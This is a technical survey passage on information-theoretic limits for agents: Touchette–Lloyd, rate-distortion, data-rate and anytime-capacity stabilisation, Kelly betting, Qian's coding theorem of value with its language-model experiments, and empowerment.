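In the fellow's main example, rain and dry weather are equally likely, and an agent has to go outside with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is dry. It can also stay indoors, which counts as failure. Suppose the agent succeeds 99% of the time in both kinds of weather. The weather has 1 bit of entropy and the result (success or failure) has 0.08, so the agent removes 0.92 bits. But a blind agent can remove the full bit by always staying indoors, since it then always fails. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem therefore does not require the successful agent to have any information about the weather.

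The new baseline doesn't reward guaranteed failure. The best blind policy is to go out and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which succeeds half the time in either weather and has a loss of 1 bit. The successful agent's loss is 0.014 bits, and by the theorem its actions must carry information about the weather.

The correction is necessary because an agent's loss can fall by more than the information it uses. Suppose the goal in the running example is to match the state every time. The best blind policy has a loss of 1 bit, and the agent has a loss of log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits. The loss falls by 0.848 bits, but the mutual information is only 0.531 bits, so the correction must be at least 0.317 bits.

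The source of the correction is the difference between what the agent achieves and its goal. Compare the agent with a blurred version of itself that takes each action equally often but ignores the state. In the running example, this is a coin toss. If p is the agent's probability of an outcome in some state, p̄ the blurred version's and g the goal's, the improvement in loss is the average over states of

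Σ p log₂(p/p̄) + Σ (g − p) log₂(p/p̄).

The average of the first sum is at most the mutual information, because outcomes depend on the state only through the actions and so cannot depend on it more strongly than the actions do. The second sum, the correction, is zero if the agent reaches the goal exactly, since p then equals g. The theorem replaces the correction with a simpler upper bound, derived partly from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be when their KL divergence is small.

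The extension appeared in an unrefereed forum post, whose author disclosed that the language models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had helped significantly with the proofs. The result is easy to check by hand for an agent that reaches its goal exactly. The correction is then zero, so the blurred version's loss is at most the mutual information. The best blind policy does at least as well as the blurred version, so the agent must use at least as many bits as the baseline loss. Working through the running example also confirms that other cases need a correction, but the bound on that correction depends on the post's longer proof.

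The fellow also gives an algorithm for computing the baseline. This is useful because Touchette and Lloyd's B requires a search over every starting distribution, which can be difficult. The algorithm starts with a blind policy that takes every action equally often. When the goal is to succeed every time, each round multiplies each action's probability by the average, over the states, of that action's chance of success divided by the current policy's chance of success.

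Suppose a program has to label pictures, half of which show cats and half dogs. It can answer "cat", answer "dog" or accept an existing label that is right 90% of the time. The best blind policy always accepts the existing label, for a loss of 0.152 bits. The algorithm starts by accepting it a third of the time, rising to 47% after one round, 62% after two and 99.4% after ten, when the loss is within 0.004 bits of the minimum. The general guarantee is weaker, with an excess loss after k rounds of at most log₂(number of actions)/k, which is 0.16 bits for ten rounds here. The algorithm is a version of the Richardson–Lucy method, which astronomers use to sharpen blurred images. Other researchers had already proved an equivalent guarantee in a more general setting in 2022.

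The picture labeller also shows that the extended theorem gives only a lower bound, which may not be enough information. For a program that is always right, the bound is 0.152 bits of information about the pictures. The program actually needs a full bit, because it can never rely on the existing labels and must itself give the right answer for two equally likely kinds of picture. Finding the smallest sufficient amount requires the rate-distortion theorem.

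### Agents that act more than once

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers a single step and a single aim. They ask how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment if the agent collects rewards over many steps. The information is now about the probability that each action leads from one state to another, rather than about the environment's current state.

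Harwood and colleagues consider an environment with n states and m actions, where every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely at first. The agent sees the current state and follows a fixed rule assigning one action to each state. The reward is a non-constant function of the state. They prove that learning which rule is optimal provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With two states and two actions, this is 2 bits. The result holds for any such reward function, whether the agent maximizes total reward over a limited time, a discounted sum or a long-run average.

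The proof relies on symmetry. There are mⁿ rules, or four in the smallest case. If one rule is optimal in some environment, swapping the effects of the actions wherever it differs from a second rule creates an environment in which the second rule is optimal. Each rule is therefore optimal in an equal share of all environments, and ties are so rare that they don't affect the shares. Learning which of the four rules is optimal eliminates three quarters of the possible environments, which provides 2 bits of information.

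Because all the rules are equally likely, Shannon's source coding theorem implies that the optimal rules for a long series of random environments can be recorded in n log₂ m binary digits each, and that no code can use fewer on average. But this number doesn't measure how much information an agent needs to do well. If two actions have almost the same effects in some state, the choice between them hardly changes the reward but still counts as a full bit. An agent that may fall slightly short of the optimum can ignore such choices, so it needs less information.

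## Three tasks whose limits can be reached: choosing, stabilising and betting

Shannon's *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (1959) gives the least information needed to reproduce a message when some error is allowed. A table lists the distortion from reproducing each letter as each other letter, and the average distortion has to stay below a chosen level. The reproduction can be a different kind of thing from the letter. If the letter is a state of the world, the reproduction an action and the distortion a loss, the same theorem gives the least information an agent needs about the world to keep its average loss below that level.

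### Choosing with limited advice

Suppose an adviser sees the states of many separate cases and sends a fixed number of binary digits per case to a decision-maker, who then takes one action in each. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information between state and action at which the average loss can be at most D. Shannon proved that some system of advice can bring the average loss to D, or as close as one likes, if it uses more digits per case than R(D), and that no system can if it uses fewer. IEEE's *Rate Distortion Theory* describes the curve as a floor that no compression scheme can go below.

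In the running example, a miss has a loss of 1 and a match has a loss of 0, so an agent that matches a fair state 90% of the time has an average loss D of 0.1. For a binary state, *Rate–distortion theory* gives the formula R(D) = H(p) − H(D), where p is the probability of one of the states and H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with that probability. Here R(D) is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per case.

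The proof uses the same counts as the channel coding theorem. For 1,000 cases, the adviser and the decision-maker agree in advance on a numbered list of action strings, each 1,000 actions long. The adviser then sends the number of a string that matches the actual states in at least 900 places. Each action string matches this well for about 2⁴⁶⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible state strings, so the list needs at least about 2⁵³¹ entries to cover them all, and sending an entry's number takes 531 digits. Here the sets of matching state strings must together include every possible state string, whereas in the channel theorem sets of this size had to be kept apart. Choosing the action strings at random achieves this coverage almost completely, with few extra digits. A list of 2⁵⁵⁰ random strings, which uses 0.55 digits per case, contains thousands of good enough strings on average, so the adviser almost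 always finds one.

The converse has to cover every system of advice, including those that do well in some cases and badly in others. A message of 531 binary digits carries at most 531 bits of information about the states. Because the states are independent, this total is at least the sum of what each action reveals about its own state. Distributing the losses unevenly doesn't help, because each further cut in loss takes more bits than the last. For example, an agent that is right every time in half of the cases and 80% of the time in the rest is also right 90% of the time overall, but it needs 0.639 bits per case instead of 0.531.

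To reach the limit, the adviser has to see many states before giving any advice. An adviser who must handle each case as it comes, in whole digits, can do no better than reveal the state in 80% of cases and let the decision-maker guess in the others, which takes an average of 0.8 digits per case. Advising on even a short block of cases together is more efficient. Hamming's code has 16 codewords of seven digits, and every string of seven digits either is a codeword or differs from exactly one codeword in a single place. An adviser who sends the number of the nearest codeword uses four digits for seven cases, or 0.571 digits per case, and causes an average loss of 0.125. For the same loss, advising on one case at a time would take 0.75 digits per case, and the limit is 0.456.

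Blocks are sometimes unnecessary. Suppose the adviser must send one digit per case over a line that flips 10% of them. The line's capacity is 0.531 bits, so no code, however long its blocks, can bring the loss below 0.1. The adviser and agent can reach 0.1 without blocks if the adviser sends each state as it is and the agent copies whatever arrives. An agent that copies the readings of a sensor with a 10% error rate is therefore making the best possible use of it.

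R(D) is the least information needed to reach a given level of performance, and an agent may use more. If the state is 1 nine times in ten, R(0.1) is zero, because an agent that always chooses 1 is right 90% of the time. The agent from the running example is right 90% of the time in each state, so it has the same loss. Its actions carry 0.211 bits of information about the state, but it could do as well with none.

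Economists have used the same trade-off to model attention. In *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), Christopher Sims assumed that people can absorb only a limited amount of information, measured as mutual information, and must choose what to attend to. A common variant subtracts a fixed amount from the payoff for each bit used. If a match is worth 1 and each bit subtracts 0.315, the best accuracy in the running example is 90%, because the bits needed for higher accuracy would subtract more than the extra matches add. If the amount per bit doubles, the best accuracy falls to 75%. However, Shannon's theorem justifies measuring attention this way only when people can process many decisions together, which a shopper considering a single purchase cannot do. For such choices, using mutual information to measure attention is an assumption that only observations of people's behaviour can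 support.

### Keeping an unstable system under control

In the advice problem, a mistake in one case doesn't affect the next, but in an unstable system each error grows until a controller corrects it. Suppose the system's deviation from its target is multiplied by a at every step, and random disturbances add to it. A sensor measures the deviation and sends a message to the controller, which applies a correction. According to the data-rate theorem, the controller can keep the deviation from growing without limit if it receives more than log₂ a bits per step, but not if it receives fewer. When a = 4, it needs more than 2 bits per step. If the system is unstable in several directions, the logarithms add, so a controller needs more than 3 bits per step when the deviation doubles in one direction and quadruples in another.

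If the sensor chooses from the same number of different messages at every step, the number it needs is the whole-number part of a, plus one, as Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) found in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*. For a = 4, this is five messages, or 2.32 bits.

Suppose, for example, that no disturbance exceeds 1 in either direction, and the controller knows that the deviation lies in an interval of width w. If the sensor can send one of five messages, it narrows the interval to w/5. The next step stretches the interval fourfold to 0.8w, and the disturbance adds 2, so the width settles at 10. With only four possible messages, the width grows by 2 at every step and never settles. If the sensor has five possible messages at every tenth step and four at the others, it sends an average of 2.03 bits per step, and the width eventually varies between 82 and 100.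 The theorem therefore gives the threshold rate for control, and tighter control takes more bits.

If the disturbances have no maximum size, one of them will eventually push the deviation outside any fixed set of intervals. Kostina and colleagues designed a scheme that recovers from this without increasing the number of possible messages. When a is below 2, the sensor sends one bit per step, which usually indicates whether the deviation is positive or negative. At scheduled times, the bit indicates whether the deviation is still within the expected bounds. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections while the sensor tests larger and larger bounds, until one of them contains the deviation. The best earlier scheme reserved a message for emergencies, so it needed three possible messages per step instead of two.

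For the converse, we can count the possible corrections. If the controller receives one of M messages at each step, it can have at most Mⁿ histories after n steps, so its corrections can add up to at most Mⁿ totals. By then, the initial uncertainty has spread over a range aⁿ times as wide. The chance that the deviation lies in any fixed interval is therefore at most a constant times (M/a)ⁿ. With a = 4 and three messages, this bound falls by a quarter at every step, even if the controller knows all the disturbances in advance. The count doesn't show that exactly four messages are too few, but Kostina and colleagues use entropy to show that four messages only offset the stretching, while the disturbances keep adding uncertainty.

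The converse assumes that the uncertainty is spread over a continuous range. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an exception in which every disturbance is exactly +1 or −1. One bit per step is then enough for a = 4, because it identifies which of the two disturbances occurred. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that a controller needs a higher data rate when the system's degree of instability is not known exactly.

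### Control over a noisy line

The discussion so far assumes that every message arrives intact. Sahai and Mitter show that if the line is noisy, a Shannon capacity above log₂ a is not enough.

In their counterexample, a = 1.5. If the line is reliable and the disturbances never exceed ½, one bit per step is enough, because a controller that knows only the sign of the deviation can keep it between −2 and 2 forever. Now suppose the sensor sends the exact deviation at every step, but the line loses half of these messages at random. The capacity of this line is infinite, because a real number has unlimited digits. Whenever a message arrives, the controller can cancel the whole deviation. But a run of k losses has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, and during the run the squared deviation grows by a factor of 2.25ᵏ. The product of the two is 1.125ᵏ, which increases with k, so the average squared deviation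 grows without limit. The average size of the deviation stays bounded, because 1.5 × ½ is less than 1. Whether the line is good enough therefore depends on which average has to stay bounded, and no single capacity can capture this.

The difficulty arises because a controller's mistakes change the system's next state. An onlooker, whose mistakes have no such effect, would not face it. Suppose another controller, with a reliable line, has already stabilized the system, and the onlooker watches it through the line that loses half its messages. By guessing zero whenever a message is missing, the onlooker keeps the average squared error at no more than half the average squared deviation.

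Shannon's codes achieve reliability by making the receiver wait for a long block, and the deviation grows during the wait. Sahai and Mitter therefore define a stricter capacity. New bits reach the sender at every step, and the receiver keeps revising its estimates of all the earlier ones. The chance that any bit more than d steps old is still wrong must fall at least as fast as 2^(−αd), up to a constant factor. The anytime capacity for a given α is the highest rate at which some code meets this condition. It is called "anytime" because the receiver can use its estimates at any time, and they are more reliable the longer it has waited.

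Sahai and Mitter proved that to keep the average of the deviation's η-th power bounded, a line must have an anytime capacity of at least log₂ a at α = η log₂ a. An anytime capacity above that level is enough if the sensor can see what the controller received. In the counterexample, controlling the average square (η = 2) requires an α of 1.17, but α cannot exceed 1 because a run of d losses, which leaves the receiver with no new information, has probability 2⁻ᵈ. Controlling the average size (η = 1) requires an α of only 0.585.

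They prove that the condition is necessary by turning any successful controller into a communication system. The sender simulates an unstable system and encodes a message in the simulated disturbances. The simulated deviation multiplies at each step, so the earliest bits of the message become the leading digits of a huge number. The controller can keep the total deviation small only if its corrections nearly cancel that number. A receiver who knows the corrections can therefore read the early bits from them.

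Anytime capacity lies between Shannon's capacity, which allows a small chance of error, and zero-error capacity, which allows none. For the line with 10% errors, Shannon's capacity is 0.531 bits per use and zero-error capacity is 0. If very large deviations need only be rare, Shannon's capacity is the right measure, and this line can stabilize any system with a below 2^0.531, or 1.445. But on such a line the chance of a large deviation falls only as a power of its size, so the averages of high enough powers of the deviation are infinite whatever the controller does. If the noise is normally distributed and the sender has limited average power, Shannon's capacity is the right measure for every power of the deviation.

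An engineer can calculate a channel's Shannon capacity from a formula, and the coding theorem then shows what that number limits. Anytime capacity, by contrast, is defined as the best performance on a communication task. Sahai and Mitter's theorem shows that this task and stabilization require equally good channels, but finding a particular channel's anytime capacity is a separate problem.

### Betting on a tip

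Engineers had wanted a meaning for mutual information in settings without coding. Kelly wrote in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) that some had designed radar detectors to maximize the information rate, although nobody codes an aircraft's position before the radar detects it. He considered this unjustified without further analysis. He also rejected the general remedy of assigning a penalty to each kind of error, because such penalties depend on things outside the communication system. Instead, he looked for a situation in which the information rate itself determines how well someone does.

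His example was a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets. The teams are equally matched and the bets pay even money. In the running example, the wire is right 90% of the time. To maximize expected wealth, the gambler should stake everything on every tip. After 20 bets, the gambler would have a 12% chance of having turned one dollar into about a million, and an 88% chance of having nothing. If the betting continued indefinitely, the gambler would be certain to lose everything.

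Kelly instead maximized the long-run growth rate, measured in doublings per bet. The best stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 80% of current capital. A win then multiplies the capital by 1.8 and a loss by 0.2, so the growth rate is

0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 doublings per bet,

which is the mutual information between the tip and the result. With 18 wins in 20 bets, a dollar becomes 1,574 dollars. Staking half of the capital each time would yield 369 dollars, and staking 99% would yield 24.

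Keeping back a fifth of the capital is equivalent to betting all of it, with 90% on the team named in the tip and 10% on the other. Describing bets as splits gives a short proof of the converse, because any other split reduces the growth rate by its KL divergence from the true probabilities, which is never negative. For example, staking half is equivalent to a 75/25 split, which has a divergence of 0.105 bits and reduces the growth rate to 0.426. Kelly's proof covered only gamblers who always respond to the same tip with the same split. In 1961, Leo Breiman extended the optimality result to strategies that vary over time.

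The gambler needs many bets and the ability to reinvest the winnings, but no code or blocks. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar every time and will make an average of 80 cents a week, a figure that depends on the tip's accuracy rather than its mutual information. Entropy enters the problem because compounding makes logarithms add up over time.

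The theorem also holds for some odds that aren't fair. Suppose the bookmaker offers odds that would be fair if one of the evenly matched teams won only a quarter of the time. Without a tip, the gambler can grow the capital by 0.208 doublings per bet. With the tip, the rate rises to 0.739, so the tip again adds 0.531. But if the bookmaker keeps a commission and pays back only 1.80 dollars for each dollar bet on the winner, the gambler does best to bet nothing without a tip and 77.5% of the capital with one, and the tip adds only 0.411 doublings per bet.

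Mutual information is thus the exact value of a tip only for certain kinds of bet. In 1988 Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved that it is still an upper bound on that value for investors in general markets. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) reached a similar conclusion about biological populations, whose growth has a simple relation to information only under three assumptions that together amount to Kelly's horse race. In *To Code, or Not to Code, at the Racetrack*, Moffett and Eckford (2021) asked when a gambler with limited computing power can reach the best growth rate by coding each event separately. This works in all systems where a bet pays only if its own outcome occurs, but fails in some others, for instance when the information arrives over a line that corrupts only one of its two symbols.

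### Qian's coding theorem of value

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, extends Kelly's result from gamblers to goal-directed agents. Qian replaces money with any scarce resource an agent can reinvest, such as computing power, and defines value as the rate at which the agent turns that resource into progress towards its goal. Qian's "coding theorem of value" states that perceiving the world through a channel can raise an agent's growth rate by at most the mutual information between the world and what the agent perceives. An agent reaches this limit by dividing its resource in proportion to the updated probabilities.

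Both halves are correct for the bets that Qian describes, but both are Kelly's results. The paper acknowledges that its core is "generalized Kelly" and cites Barron and Cover for the bound. Its claimed contribution is to combine this core with theories of prices, control and AI alignment. The theory also leaves out all-or-nothing goals, because it assumes that each further unit of resource brings less progress than the last.

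A second formula in the paper gives the growth rate of an agent with false beliefs. It is the rate the agent could achieve with correct beliefs, minus the KL divergence between the true and believed probabilities. A gambler who thinks the 90% tip is 99% reliable stakes 98% of their capital. The divergence is 0.208 bits, so the growth rate is 0.323 instead of 0.531. A gambler who thinks the tip is 99.99% reliable loses money in the long run.

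The first four versions of the paper also contained a false theorem that the growth rates of a group of agents cannot add up to more than the information their perceptions jointly carry about the world. An outside reviewer found a counterexample in which two agents with perfect tips and separate funds each grow at the maximum rate. The claim also fails for imperfect tips. Two independent 90% tips on the same fair event jointly carry 0.742 bits, but if two gamblers get one tip each, their growth rates add up to 1.062 doublings per bet. The corrected theorem applies only to a group that pools both its money and its evidence, and therefore acts as a single agent. The paper's section on limits still repeats a version of the false claim.

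Qian tested the theory on small language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice or classification questions, and Qian tabulated its answers against the correct ones. Qian used this table to calculate the mutual information between the correct answer and the model's answer, and to work out how a gambler should bet after seeing the model's answer. Qian then calculated how fast the gambler's money would have grown on held-out questions. Across 30 combinations of model and subject, each additional bit of information was associated with 0.935 additional doublings of the gambler's money. With reasoning, step-by-step execution and programming tasks added, this figure was 0.953 across 42 combinations.

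These slopes are close to the 1 that the theorem predicts, but the models didn't bet or reinvest anything. Qian points out that growth equals information by arithmetic on the questions used to make the table. On new questions, the two should stay close if a model keeps making the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that the models' error patterns were stable. Nobody has independently replicated it.

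In a later experiment, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 bet against one another for a shared pool. The differences between their growth rates matched the differences in their information to within 0.046 nats. This match follows from Kelly's formula, because the odds are the same for all the agents and cancel when we subtract one growth rate from another, though Qian presents it as part of a prediction that none of the combined theories makes alone. One supporting check failed because agents with identical information did not end up equally rich. Qian could not test a separate prediction about how far a group's goals drift from their target, because the agents' goals did not stay as diverse as the theory assumes.

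### What the limits measure

The theorems on choosing, stabilizing and betting have a practical converse like the one Touchette and Lloyd proved for entropy reduction, and methods exist that reach or approach each limit. The limits relate information to performance on a task that has already been specified. In the control problem, log₂ a depends only on the system being controlled, so it is the same for a brilliant controller and a clumsy one. In the betting problem, the mutual information depends on the wire and the games, and it stays at 0.531 bits even if the gambler ignores every tip. The gambler's skill affects how close the actual growth rate comes to the limit.

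The goal also has to be specified separately. An agent that mismatches the state 90% of the time has a loss of 0.9 if the goal is to match and 0.1 if the goal is to mismatch, and the theorem doesn't determine which loss table is the agent's own. Reaching the limit doesn't require anything we would normally call agency either, since a wire from the sensor to a motor is enough in the running example. The theorems also put no limit on computation. The proof allows an adviser to search a list of 2⁵⁵⁰ random strings, which would be impossible in practice.

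The lock with 20 switches shows how much the information a task requires can differ from a measure of optimization. If the combination changes at random every day, an agent that always opens the lock needs 20 bits of information a day. If the combination never changes, a blind policy that always sets the same switches opens the lock every time, so the required rate is zero. With random settings as the default, the agent achieves 20 bits of optimization in both cases. If the task were to reproduce the agent's whole behaviour, rather than to match a changing state, the fixed combination would require information too.

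## Empowerment: channel capacity from actions to later observations

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, or the number of bits the agent could send to its own future observations through its choice of actions. It does not require a goal, whereas in choosing, stabilizing and betting, somebody has to specify the agent's goal, and information flows the other way, from the world to the agent.

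Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for one quantity that any creature would do well to increase. A bacterium benefits from sugar, a chimpanzee from status and a person from money, and each of these widens the choice of what to do next. To measure such choice, they imagine an agent that picks a sequence of n actions in advance, carries it out and then reads its sensor once. The agent's body and surroundings determine how probable each reading is after each sequence. The empowerment of the starting state is

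E = max I(action sequence; sensor reading),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the sequence at random.

When actions have deterministic results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, considers an agent on an infinite grid that can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and whose sensor reads its position. There are 3,125 sequences of five moves, but many end in the same cell. The agent can reach 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 + 1 = 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits. In the corner of a large walled grid, it can reach only 21 cells in five moves, so its empowerment is 4.39 bits.

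Empowerment is lower when actions have unreliable effects. Suppose one button turns a lamp on and another turns it off, and each does the opposite 10% of the time. The channel from button to lamp is then the same as Shannon's line with 10% errors, so the agent has 0.531 bits of empowerment. This is true even if the agent always presses the same button, because empowerment depends on the actions available to it rather than the ones it takes.

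### Sending messages to one's own sensors

Empowerment is a channel capacity, so the channel coding theorem applies to it. The task is to send messages from actions to later sensor readings, and the resource is the number of times the agent carries out an action sequence. With the lamp, a long message takes slightly under two presses per binary digit, and no code can send it reliably with fewer. On the grid, a single sequence of five moves conveys any one of 61 messages without error. Empowerment is matched to this task because it is both a rate that codes can approach and the limit that no reliable code can exceed.

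But few agents need to send their later selves a message about their actions, and an agent that remembers its actions learns nothing from such a message. Klyubin and colleagues assume an agent without memory to keep the argument simple, but they allow memory to be counted as part of the sensor. If it is, five remembered moves with five options each give log₂ 3,125 = 11.6 bits from every cell, so empowerment is the same in a corner as in the open.

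The theorem also requires many uses of the same channel, so something has to return the agent to its starting cell after every sequence. Without these resets, the agent could keep moving and read its position after every step. On the open grid it would then send log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits per move, or 11.6 bits in five moves, which is almost twice its empowerment. An agent that started in a corner could first walk out of it, and those few moves would hardly matter in a long transmission. The long-run rate is therefore the same from the corner as from the middle, so it doesn't reflect the difference between 4.39 and 5.93 bits that empowerment was meant to capture.

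The 2005 definition fixes the actions in advance, so the agent cannot use feedback from what it sees along the way. In the running example, the agent therefore has no empowerment over whether its action matches the state. If it can instead choose between two rules, copying the 90% sensor or doing the opposite, it has 0.531 bits of empowerment, the same as under Wentworth's measure. Most recent work uses such rules, called skills, as the channel's input.

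### Horizon, sensor and energy

Empowerment also depends on the chosen number of moves. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that a cell's empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits for one move and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits for ten. With ten moves, the most empowered cells were roughly those with the shortest average path to the rest of the maze. With enough moves, the agent could reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell would have an empowerment of 6.64 bits.

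The choice of sensor matters as much. Suppose the open grid contains a box that the agent can push. If the sensor reads the positions of both the agent and the box, an agent near the box has up to 7.79 bits of empowerment, because it can reach the same cell while leaving the box in different places. If the sensor reads only the agent's position, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. Klyubin and colleagues accept that empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. A neurosurgeon may see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives the effect has no empowerment over it. An animal in a dark cave gains empowerment if it can produce a flash that it can see, even if the flash is useless.

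When positions are continuous, empowerment depends on the sensor's precision. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) had to assume some random noise, because without it every action leads to a distinguishable reading and empowerment is always at its maximum. The amount of noise can then change which of two agents has more empowerment. Suppose one agent can stop anywhere along a 100-metre track and another can stop anywhere in a square metre. If their sensors resolve 10 centimetres, the first can distinguish about 1,000 positions and the second about 100, so the first has more empowerment. If the sensors resolve one millimetre, the counts are 100,000 and 1,000,000, and the second has more.

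Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring empowerment per joule instead. This is the largest possible ratio of mutual information to the expected energy of the actions. It is an example of capacity per unit cost, which already had a coding theorem, as ordinary capacity does. Suppose a lamp is on 10% of the time if the agent waits and 90% of the time if it presses a button, and that a press takes one joule. If waiting takes no energy, the limit is the KL divergence between the two distributions, 2.54 bits per joule. The agent approaches this limit by pressing very rarely, which lets the timing of each press carry more information, but it then sends information very slowly.

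If the agent also uses a joule per step to stay switched on, the best ratio falls to 0.37 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend reporting idle energy separately from the energy of control, and publishing the whole curve of capacity against energy budget. They describe the results as specific to the benchmark, since the horizon, the resets and the sensor's resolution all affect them.

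### Readiness for a goal not yet known

Many agents do need to prepare for a goal they will learn only later. Jung and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the penalty kicker and so stands in the middle of the goal. They also computed empowerment for a simulated taxi on a small grid, with a horizon of three actions. Empowerment was higher in the centre than in the corners, and it rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, near the destination. A taxi driver should go to those places, although the program had no information about fares. But picking up and delivering passengers were the only ways the taxi could change anything apart from its own position, so the example favours a measure that counts effects.

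A theorem makes the connection with readiness more precise. Each plan open to an agent produces some probability distribution over outcomes. We look for one central distribution q that is as close as possible to all of them, judged by the plan that is furthest away. The redundancy–capacity theorem states that

capacity = min over q of max over plans of D(p‖q),

where p is the distribution that a plan produces and D is KL divergence.

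On the open grid, the best q gives each of the 61 cells equal probability. Any plan that is certain to end in a particular cell is then log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits from q, which is the capacity. If q instead gave one cell half the probability and divided the rest equally, a plan ending in that cell would be 1 bit from q, but a plan ending in any other cell would be 6.91 bits away. For the lamp, the best q gives the two outcomes equal probability, and each button's distribution is 0.531 bits from it.

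Suppose the agent picks plans at random, with mutual information I between plan and outcome. For any q, the average divergence of the plans from q equals I plus the divergence of the average outcome distribution from q, so it is at least I. The largest divergence is at least the average, and I can equal the capacity, so no q brings the largest divergence below the capacity. To show that some q brings it down to the capacity, let the agent pick plans with probabilities that attain capacity, and let q be the average outcome distribution. No plan's divergence from this q can exceed the capacity, because picking such a plan slightly more often would increase the mutual information, which is already at its maximum.

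The theorem's name comes from data compression. Suppose a clerk and a colleague both record the outcomes of many cases, but only the colleague knows the agent's plan in each. By coding the outcomes in long blocks, the clerk can keep the extra length of the record to about the capacity per case, even for the worst series of plans. No code has a smaller worst-case excess. So empowerment is also the limit for this compression task, although the clerk performs it rather than the agent.

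### Practising before the reward is known

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) applies the theorem to algorithms that train an agent in a collection of skills before it receives any reward. These algorithms maximise the mutual information between the skill and the states the agent visits, so an observer who saw the agent's state could often guess which skill it was using.

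The proof represents each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with earlier times weighted more heavily. The achievable distributions form a solid with flat faces and corners. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these shares, so some corner is best for any reward function, and every corner is best for some reward function. Maximizing mutual information places the skills at the corners furthest from the skills' average distribution.

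Eysenbach and colleagues then set up a game in which the agent picks a starting distribution over states, an adversary picks a reward, and the agent moves to a new distribution. The agent's loss is the reward it still misses plus the KL divergence of the new distribution from the starting one. They prove that the smallest loss the agent can guarantee equals the maximum mutual information between skill and state. The agent achieves this loss by starting from the average of the best skills, which in practice means picking one of those skills at random.

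The agent can always move to the best corner, where it misses no reward and its loss is only the divergence. The adversary can force this move by making the rewards so large that any shortfall would be worse. The game therefore depends only on how far the furthest corner is from the starting distribution, and the redundancy–capacity theorem gives the best starting distribution.

Both halves hold, and their bounds are equal. The difficulty is with the first of the five questions, whether the task is stated without the measure. The game doesn't mention capacity, but its penalty for adapting is measured in KL divergence, so an answer in bits is less surprising than it looks. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this penalty corresponds to one exact step of natural gradient descent, a training method that measures the size of a change by KL divergence. They call this picture of learning idealized,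 because it ignores how an agent collects data and adjusts its parameters. If the penalty were measured in hours of practice instead, the theorem doesn't show that capacity would still be the limit.

They also found that the learned skills don't include the best policy for every reward. The best collection never needs more distinct skills than there are states, but the solid can have many more corners than that.

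### Centres of the reachable world

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) examines what these results imply about where an agent should go. Earlier researchers had conjectured that increasing empowerment helps with a wide range of goals, and had noticed that highly empowered states tend to be central. The paper distinguishes two quantities that researchers often confuse. Potential empowerment is the capacity, the most mutual information that any skills could achieve from a state. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular agent achieves with the skills it has. A hiker who wants potential empowerment climbs to a peak from which many trails lead down, while one who maximizes effective empowerment takes different trails down on different occasions.

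Their first theorem extends the one about skills to every starting state. The potential empowerment of a state is the radius, in KL divergence, of the set of distributions that the agent can reach from it. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore looks for the state with the largest radius. In one simulation, a key at the end of a corridor opened the closed parts of a five-by-five grid. The agent fetched the key and then went to the middle of the grid. Without the key, the middle would not have been central among the states the agent could reach.

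The radius theorem holds for the capacity, but not for the mutual information of every behaviour. Someone who presses the lamp's "on" button nine times in ten has an effective empowerment of 0.211 bits, although the "off" button's distribution is 1.79 bits from the average. Someone who always presses "on" has zero effective empowerment, even if a lit lamp is exactly what they want. So effective empowerment can indicate an agent's ability only if the agent's goals vary.

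A second result expresses empowerment in terms of attempts. Suppose an agent keeps restarting from the same state until it reaches a certain outcome. Empowerment is the average logarithm of how many times longer this takes with randomly chosen skills than with one fixed skill. With the lamp, pressing random buttons takes 2 attempts on average to produce a given result. The button meant for that result takes 1.11 attempts, a gain of 0.85 bits, and the other button takes 10, a loss of 2.32 bits. The intended result occurs 90% of the time, so the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.531 bits.

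This identity is exact and comes from rewriting mutual information, but it again relies on resets. Ji and colleagues prove a similar identity, for a slightly different kind of empowerment, in which the agent moves from one skill to the next without restarting. Both identities help explain why doorways have high empowerment. In grids divided by a wall with a gap, the gap had the most empowerment when the horizon was long, because an agent standing there reaches one side or the other much sooner if it commits to a direction.

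### Where information and reward diverge

Ji and colleagues also prove a lower bound on reward for worlds with finitely many states. Suppose the reward in each state is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the agent sees the rewards before choosing its skill. In the simplest case, where the variance of each reward equals the number of states, the agent's average reward is at least about 0.34 times the mutual information in bits.

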